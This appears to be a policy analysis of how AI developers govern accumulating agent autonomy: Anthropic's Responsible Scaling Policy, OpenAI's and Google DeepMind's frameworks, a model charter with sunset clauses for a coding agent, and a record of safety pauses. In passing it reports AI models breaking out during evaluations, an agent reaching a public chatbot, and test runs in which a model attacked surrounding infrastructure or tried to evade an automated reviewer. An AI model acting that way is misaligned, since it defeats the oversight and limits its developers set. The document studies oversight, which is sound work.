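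If a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A company makes this argument when it says its own system adds little risk because rivals' systems already pose the same risk. A developer of coding agents could usefully copy this rule, since "our competitors already sell it" is the argument reviewers will hear most often in a cumulative review. But Anthropic names nobody to judge whether the argument plays a major role. That judgement probably falls first to the chief executive and the officer, who would lose sole control of the decision by answering yes.

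The Responsible Scaling Officer approves model decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees resources for the policy, interprets its wording, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. One person therefore holds several of the five jobs. Someone with that much authority can act quickly, but staff who think the officer has misread the policy would be taking their complaint to that same officer.

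Anthropic has partly dealt with this. Staff can report possible violations anonymously or by name, and can choose between several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient is a board member. The board receives a quarterly account of all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Under the policy, the company also promises protection from retaliation and limits its use of non-disparagement agreements. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), a revision released internally in February created a route for informal questions. This route may be important because an engineer who notices a missing entry in a record of increments may not be sure that anyone has broken a rule.

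About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but it doesn't assess substantive outcomes. If a company checked a coding agent the same way, the reviewer would notice a skipped assessment or a missing signature, but could pass a comparison whose test tasks were far too easy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the policy's February 2026 version and conclude that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Version 3.4 requires that approval only in the marginal-risk case. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be board approval for any permission above a certain level of autonomy, such as permission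 to change live software without human review.

### What the board and the trustees can do

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

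The trustees are well placed to be independent. When announcing the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. But their power over products is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that, under the powers in the share prospectus, the trust can elect and remove directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a feature against management's will, it might have to replace directors, who would then instruct or replace the chief executive. The trust is unlikely to go that far over automatic merges.

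The trustees' knowledge is also limited. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs among them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The company must regularly brief the trustees on model training, capability tests and safeguards, which gives them a starting point, but they would still depend on the staff whose decisions they were examining.

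Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that releases of dangerous models go to Anthropic's board. The Responsible Scaling Policy partly fills that gap. It gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and involves the board for marginal risk arguments. But the policy covers catastrophic risk, and its approval procedure provides little guidance on who would decide to withdraw auto mode if accidents in customers' code became more common.

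### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from AI models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release.

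Unlike the advisory group, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. The committee sits within the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its power to halt releases is the clearest published veto at any of the three developers, but it probably wouldn't help much with small increments of autonomy. The committee may never hear about an increment such as Auto-review, which involved no new model.

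The committee's independence is harder to judge. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, which led Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, to tell Stokel-Walker that it is hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

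OpenAI made few changes to this structure in the first half of 2026. In May it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to Californian law and the EU Code, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). But in August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the division of powers may change.

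The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for corporate governance bodies to approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Its examples are the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In April 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the first, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the second. Senior insiders should know the models well and have the standing to object. But the framework doesn't specify which council decides in a given case, so an outsider can't tell whose approval is needed. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so the bodies may have changed.

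OpenAI's boardroom crisis shows the risk of relying on formal power alone. A board may be unable to dismiss a chief executive whom staff and investors support, even though dismissal is its greatest power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show how a dispute over a dangerous product would end. A right to hold back one feature is much easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because nobody has to risk the company over it.

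### A charter for the coding agent

The invented company could put its rules on one page. This charter makes the head of risk the review owner.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The review covers every permission the agent has gained since the reference version, and what customers let it do in practice. |
| Record | Before each launch, the product team records the new permission, who approved it and which safeguards the approval relied on. |
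| Who calls a review | The head of risk calls it. The safety team or the board's risk committee can also demand one. |
| Triggers | A full comparison with the reference version takes place every January, after a serious incident, and before any increment that removes a safeguard named in the record. A new underlying model triggers a repeat of the comparison tests. |
| Assessment | The safety team assesses the agent. Nobody who built or approved an increment takes part. |
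| Decision and veto | The head of risk decides within 14 days of the assessment and can refuse or withdraw any permission. The product head cannot override this. |
| Appeal | The product head can appeal to the chief executive within five working days. The permission stays off during the appeal. The chief executive can restore it only with written reasons and the risk committee's consent. |
| Rivals | If the case for a permission rests on what rivals offer, it goes straight to the risk committee. |
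| Enforcement | The engineers who run the live service switch a permission off within two working days, without the product head's approval. |
| If nobody decides | All permissions expire on 31 January and 31 July. Any permission without a signed renewal switches off. The head of risk can extend each one once, by 14 days. Customers get 30 days' notice of every expiry date. |
| Checking | Internal audit compares the record with the live settings twice a year and reports to the risk committee. |
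| Protection | Pay for the head of risk does not depend on the agent's sales or use, and dismissal needs the risk committee's consent. |
| Changes | The risk committee approves changes to the charter. A change that weakens it takes effect only after the next full comparison. |

In the example, the trigger for removed safeguards would have caught automatic merges before they launched in month 12, because they removed the human code review that the entry for file edits relied on. It would have missed website access in month 9, which removed no safeguard but exposed the agent to text written by strangers. The January comparison has to catch such interactions.

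The charter costs more than the single yearly comparison in the earlier estimate. The July renewal adds about $100,000 in staff time. Extra comparisons add about $150,000, assuming one serious incident every two years. Repeating the tests for three new models a year adds another $150,000 if each repeat costs $50,000. Before counting lost customers, costs rise from $600,000 to $1 million, even without further delays to new features. If the agent fails its review and the company withdraws automatic merges, the company now breaks even only if at most 1.25% of customers leave, down from 3.25%, unless the extra checks prevent incidents that the yearly comparison would miss. A company with thinner margins might keep the veto and the expiry dates, which cost little, and repeat the tests only for major new models.

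A chief executive may dislike a charter that lets a subordinate refuse. The charter will be easiest to adopt before anyone knows the result of the first comparison, when the product head doesn't yet have a particular feature to defend.

### Why an "off" default needs less power

A sunset clause requires whoever wants to keep a feature to obtain a renewal, but under a cap on a feature that customers already use, the person who wants it removed has to obtain an order. This difference matters most when the people in charge are busy or would rather avoid the dispute.

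Suppose the chief executive settles a dispute over automatic merges before the deadline with probability d, and sides with the product head, who wants to keep the feature, in a share q of settled disputes. If the feature stays on until somebody orders it off, the probability that it is still on after the deadline is 1 − d(1 − q). If it goes off at the deadline unless somebody renews it, the probability is dq. With d = 0.6 and q = 0.8, these probabilities are 88% and 48%. The difference is always 1 − d, the probability that the dispute isn't settled in time.

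So a sunset clause protects a weak review owner against delay and neglect, but not against a chief executive who has decided to keep the feature. If every dispute reaches a decision (d = 1), the feature survives 80% of the time whichever default applies.

A cap that the company sets before launch also starts with the feature off, but it has to survive every later attempt to lift it, and one defeat can end it for good. If the product head asks for automatic merges every quarter and the review owner has a 90% chance of winning each time, the cap has a 43% chance of lasting two years (0.9 to the power of 8). Under a sunset clause, an owner who fails to block a renewal in January can raise the same objection in July, when the evidence may be better.

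These advantages depend on how the company builds the expiry. If the date exists only in a spreadsheet, someone still has to order the engineers to switch the feature off, so the owner needs the same power as before. The live service therefore has to check the date and switch the feature off automatically.

When a permission expires under the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, the agent keeps working but needs a person's approval for any action it used to take alone. The inconvenience is deliberate, since it pushes the accountable manager to renew, revise or end the permission. This could work well inside one company. If an AI developer applied the same rule to its products, it would inconvenience thousands of customers, who would press for a quick renewal rather than a careful one, and the restored approval prompts would add little safety. For automatic merges, a better fallback is to let the agent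 prepare the change and have a person read the finished code before merging it.

### Signs that the owner has lost control

An owner whose bonus depends on use of the agent may favour renewal in every close judgement without breaking a rule. An unbroken run of renewals is therefore a warning, although it could also mean that the agent is safe. Internal audit can check by planting a renewal request with missing evidence or a known flaw in the tests and seeing whether anybody refuses it. Anthropic's study of permission prompts used planted commands in a similar way. Shares in the company create a similar conflict to bonuses and are harder to avoid, since they are a common part of pay in technology companies. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gives its employees a daily price for their shares.

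If the review's owner can only advise, it matters how the board learns about rejected advice. A chief executive may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, and if this never happens, the advisers may be recommending only what they expect to be accepted. But a board that hears only the final decision can't tell whether the chief executive considered the advice or rejected it out of habit. Because the charter requires written reasons, the risk committee has a record from which to count rejections.

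Extensions are the easiest failure to measure. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends tracking overdue renewals, renewals without recorded evidence, and the time between a warning event and the change in the agent's settings. It treats a lag of days as sometimes tolerable, but a lag of a quarter as proof that nobody enforced the change. Without the charter's limit of one extension, four 14-day extensions would prolong a six-month permission by almost two months, and each would look minor to whoever signed it, just as each increment of autonomy does.

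A missed deadline can lead to a longer one, as it did at Anthropic. In its review of the policy's first year, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was trivial and the reason is plausible, but in three of the four shortfalls that Anthropic listed, part of the remedy was to change the policy's wording. The public knows this only because Anthropic published it, which a company trying to hide the pattern would not have done. For an agent that gains five increments in a year, though, the longer interval would let two or three increments accumulate between reviews instead of one or two.

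Letting people rewrite the rules that bind them is a problem even when they mean well. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened control. Version 3.2, for example, let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened control, as when version 3.4 reduced the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive for a growing company. Williams and Freund welcome frequent revision because they doubt current safety frameworks will remain adequate, and they prefer honest limits to promises a company won't keep.

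The number of revisions is therefore a poor guide to whether a review is weakening, and their timing is a better one. A company that relaxes its charter in the weeks between a bad assessment and the decision on it probably wants to avoid acting on the result, whatever reason it gives. This is why the charter delays any weaker rule until after the next full comparison. The risk committee could still repeal that delay, but it would have to do so openly, while considering the failed assessment.

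## What developers have kept up alone, and what they have dropped

Frontier developers (companies that train some of the most capable AI models) have made safety promises on their own since 2023. By December 2026 they had kept some and dropped others, and that record is the best available test of unilateral adoption. The test is indirect because the promises concern catastrophic risks, training runs and unreleased models, not features customers use every day.

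### Regular assessments lasted, at longer intervals

Anthropic has the longest record because, as Williams and Freund note, it was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. It initially promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024, it changed the rule to leave time for more thorough tests, requiring a full assessment once effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both makes a fourfold rise. Post-training improvements are gains made after the main training, for example from fine-tuning or better tools.

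Both triggers counted the change since the last full assessment, as a cumulative autonomy review does, so small improvements could add up until they required a new assessment. The six-month limit could easily be reached before a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic supposes, in an example in its current policy, that effective compute grows ninefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months.

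Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. This schedule is no looser than the 2024 rule's. The company also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. Each Risk Report must also cover safeguards that have changed, and riskier models that staff have begun using internally, since the previous report. A coding-agent company could adopt the same practice, so that it would have to explain in a January report why it had turned on automatic merges in December.

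Anthropic has already changed the reference point for unreleased models once. In the February version, it included an internal model if the model could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. By July, an internal model counted only if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceeded those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Because the comparison stays fixed between reports, the July rule can catch several small steps that add up during that time, but it can miss small steps from one report to the next. Anthropic partly addresses this weakness by also assessing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, which doesn't depend on any earlier version.

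Anthropic has kept regular assessment through nine versions of its policy, but a bad result no longer has the same consequence. In the earlier versions, Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Now it can publish a report that finds high risk and proceed anyway, if it explains why the benefits justify this. The worked example of the coding agent had the same gap between assessing risk and acting on the result.

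### Hard limits became checkpoints and recommendations

Anthropic's closest equivalent to an autonomy cap was a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the 2023 policy, a model that reached the threshold would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically make those safeguards mandatory.

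Another early promise was dropped less visibly. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are tiers of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Obsolete, the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to warn before a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but had not flagged it in its main version history.

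The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. At the higher thresholds, that would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect a model from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had previously promised to meet some of these requirements itself. It also dropped a threshold for models that can do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and with it a promise to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

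Anthropic gave up promises that would have burdened it only in the future and, as Williams and Freund stress, did not lower any safeguard already in place. The promises were weaker than many readers had thought, because an escape clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. But Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could relax, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

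Anthropic changed some of the remaining thresholds again within months. In February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered systems that could significantly help people who wanted to make them. By July, it covered only systems that could replace scarce human experts. But Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse, so it is hard to say whether the threshold became looser or stricter overall. A company that changes a threshold this often will struggle to show that it has kept to it.

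### The argument over the pause promise

Anthropic justified the split with the collective action problem described earlier, and added that a developer that paused alone could lose its ability to do safety research. The company also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected competition to make it harmful, although the company had not yet lost its position by keeping it. The episode is therefore better evidence of what one developer expected of its rivals than of what rivals actually do.

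Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave more practical reasons. He wanted such policies mainly to push companies to build safeguards and to try out rules that governments could adopt later, rather than to bring about a voluntary pause. He credits the old policy with getting many parts of Anthropic to work together on making its models resist misuse. But he thought that models might reach the next thresholds within about two years, and that the company could not protect them against state-backed attackers by then without a pause that might last years.

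Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which a company can't show that a risk is low, but nobody can show convincingly that it is high. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He fears that a company that paused alone in such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm. The old policy also gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

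A cumulative autonomy review could create the same incentive. If a bad result always meant returning the coding agent to its January version, its assessors would be under great pressure to find a good one. The company can reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance on smaller responses, such as cutting unattended work from eight hours to two, or having a person read the riskier half of the changes the agent now merges by itself.

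Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and they view the new policy more positively than they did at first. But they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. They don't expect a report that finds unacceptable risk but defends deployment to provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat but not its new reports. They argue that if only joint action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely.

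They prefer honest limits partly because of the escape clause. A company that kept the promise and then used the clause would have had a reason to argue it was adding little risk, even when it was adding a lot.

The collective action argument works best for a long pause in developing new models and is much weaker for a product review. A developer that switches off automatic merges for six months keeps its researchers, its newest model and its influence on policy. It loses some customers, which matters, but Anthropic's argument does not rest on that loss.

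### Pauses and withheld releases

Developers have delayed releases for safety reasons without having firmly promised to do so. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests. This was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, and OpenAI released it in early August.

Anthropic accepted a longer delay with its Mythos model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If those dates are right, Anthropic was withholding a model in the same month that it published a policy without its earlier promise to pause. Because the company had not promised this delay,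 neither its rivals nor the public could have relied on it.

OpenAI's main pauses followed incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, OpenAI also paused any work with Astra, its next model, that did not meet stricter security controls. Fortune (2026) described the training pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns.

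OpenAI resumed work in stages, giving safety research priority for the new, more secure environments. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, said "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

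Anthropic meanwhile seemed to continue at full speed. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On the same day it made auto mode the default on several paid plans. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic may therefore have been partly paused without OpenAI knowing, and in the repeated game described earlier, companies can reward restraint only if they can see it.

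ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

OpenAI's September pause was broader than its August one. According to the Press Trust of India, it covered other training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and any use of tools by them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, the company cited the pause's competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits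 on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this disadvantage to argue for common standards. Neither news account quantifies the disadvantage or gives an end date for the pause.

Of the releases that developers have withheld, GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant to product autonomy. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model. In one test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused an action. In another, which gave models a chance to attack the infrastructure around a task, Astra never tried to, while the earlier GPT-5.6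 Sol tried in 56% of runs. OpenAI ran both tests itself, without the usual cyber safeguards. If the next version had trouble staying within its authority so soon afterwards, a company cannot assume that good test results for one model will hold for the next.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's most recent delay is the closest to a review held on schedule, because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out proposals for AI legislation and steps Anthropic had taken alone. The company had moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that it was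 moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months that he thinks separate US models from Chinese ones. These fractions probably overstate the loss, since some of the work done during the delay may save time later.

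Rivals kept releasing new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts commentary. Anthropic also kept releasing models after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called in September for slower gains in capability. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more models on 9 November, shortly before its stock market listing. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, so customers may eventually notice the slowdown.

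Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The author still believes Anthropic moved something. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is fairly credible. The disclosure doesn't show whether the safety work was finished when training resumed.

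### No customer lost a feature

None of these measures took an existing autonomy increment away from customers or put an expiry date on one. The companies held back training runs and unreleased models, which customers had never used. For the hypothetical coding agent, the equivalent would be postponing a sixth increment. These measures are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would withdraw automatic merges after thousands of teams had come to depend on them.

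The nearest case is OpenAI's release of Astra. The model comes with a monitor that stops activity it classifies as potentially unauthorized. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. When another company's software uses the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, and said it planned to reduce these interruptions. Customers therefore got a less autonomous Astra than OpenAI could have sold them, but the restriction came with a more capable model, which makes it much easier to accept than a restriction on the agent they already have.

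For features already on sale, Claude Code's auto mode increased autonomy rather than withdrawing it. It is therefore largely untested whether one company would withdraw autonomy on its own after a failed review, and the sunset clause is largely untested too.

### What separates the measures that lasted

| Measure | Length or cost when adopted | Incident beforehand | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
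| Anthropic's regular assessments (2023) | Repeated, but limited each time | No | Kept, at longer intervals |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections (2025) | Continuing, fairly well understood | No | Kept |
| Autonomous-replication threshold (2023) | Unknown | No | Became a checkpoint |
| Implied promise to pause (2023) | Possibly years | No | Dropped |
| Mythos held back (2026) | About four months in the end | None reported | Ended in June |
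| OpenAI's August pause (2026) | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Yes | Most work resumed under new controls |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay (2026) | At least six weeks | No, by its own account | Due to end in January |

The clearest difference between what companies kept and what they dropped is whether they could foresee the burden. Anthropic kept assessments it could plan and safeguards it had already built, and dropped promises that might have required it to stop for years. Companies accepted delays of weeks or a few months when they could choose when to resume. This favours reviews with a fixed budget and a deadline. In the worked example, one extra week of delay would wipe out the company's gain from a successful re-baselining, and a second would cause a loss.

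Incidents help prompt developers to act, but developers have also acted without one. OpenAI's August and September pauses followed alarms that the company could hardly ignore. No such alarm prompted Anthropic's regular assessments or its November decision, although it made that decision in a year when several developers had disclosed break-ins by their own models. Public concern about those incidents may have made caution easier for every developer. Only the regular assessments have continued through quiet years.

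A lead over rivals probably makes restraint easier too. Anthropic had a lead of several months with Mythos and gave up part of it. But OpenAI paused twice while close competitors kept releasing models, so a lead does not seem necessary when the danger is obvious. Nobody can reliably separate the effects of incidents, leads and public pressure, because there are so few cases and all three were changing at the same time.

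Staff may influence a developer's decisions as much as rivals do. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring, where he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name such practices because they want to seem a good fit. If restraint does help keep staff, the earlier estimate of private gains was too low. The benefit is likely to be larger for a dangerous new model than for automatic merges, because few engineers would resign over automatic merges.

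Freedman also expects market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a company to determine how long such efforts last and how thorough they are. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees the August pause as a positive sign, but defines good pacing as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that definition, the length of a pause is a poor measure of its success, because a company could wait six weeks and learn nothing.

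### How far to trust the reported costs

Almost every estimate of what restraint costs a company comes from the company itself. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, but he gives no amount, and neither does OpenAI in its remarks on the cost of stricter security. Both companies have reasons to stress their sacrifices, which make them look responsible and support their case for rules that also bind rivals. They have reason to play down those sacrifices when they speak to investors, although Anthropic did warn in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

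The stock market offers little independent evidence. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day. The company had raised $81 billion at its listing less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford a six-week delay more easily than a start-up could. The public record is also skewed towards successes, because companies announce the pauses they take and rarely mention the ones they considered and rejected. thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

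Anthropic's rule for new models indicates more concretely what a developer will accept alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using the model for research on more capable successors, though safety work can start at once. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the waiting period as experimental. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic waits now, when its rivals don't have to wait.

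## Writing commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer can make a competitor-contingent commitment, which is a promise that applies only if its rivals behave in a stated way. For example, it can promise now to do more if they do the same. This is a middle option between acting alone and waiting for a law. It would suit the invented company with the coding agent, which loses money on an autonomy cap if it acts alone but gains if every comparable agent has the same cap.

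The published examples all concern catastrophic risks from new models, not permissions for a coding agent, so they are only a guide to how such a clause might work in a review of accumulated autonomy.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic lists three commitments that depend on what rivals do in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase.

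In the first scenario, Anthropic has a clear lead. It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. Anthropic then delays development and release until it has a strong argument that its safeguards contain catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is a lower standard than the clear evidence needed to trigger it. Delay also shrinks the lead, so if rivals are three months behind, the delay can last three months at most.

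In the second scenario, rivals have strong safety measures. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and would delay its own models until it could. The promise doesn't apply if even one of these rivals is careless. If there are four, and each has an independent 70% chance of making a strong case and proving it to Anthropic, there is only a 24% chance that the promise applies.

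The third scenario covers models of any capability and needs only one rival. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and Anthropic could introduce an equivalent at similar or lower cost. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort" to catch up, which need not include delaying a model. Williams and Freund value this clause because it supports a race to the top, and encourage other companies to copy it. For coding agents, it would spread cheap improvements such as a better way to run comparison tests. It would do less to spread autonomy caps, because most of a cap's cost is lost customers. A company whose customers prefer speed could honestly say that a cap would cost it more than it cost a rival whose customers prefer caution.

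None of the three would oblige Anthropic to delay a model in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is where commercial pressure is greatest. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other situations and would "strongly consider" doing so, but does not commit to it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky describes these clauses as an attempt to signal intentions, not to solve a coordination problem, and considers both their benefits and drawbacks fairly small. He also doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some of those close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. A conditional promise won't sway a company that would rather race than have everyone slow down.

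### Clauses that let a developer loosen

Anthropic's three commitments can only raise its safeguards, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses that let them lower theirs, or accept weaker ones, because of what rivals do.

OpenAI's clause is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI still applied it to Astra on 1 September. The clause may therefore change. It covers the case in which another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce its own safeguards against that danger, on three conditions:

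- It judges that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If a rival has already released a poorly protected model, the group may accept safeguards it would otherwise have rejected. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the clause's three conditions don't apply to these judgments.

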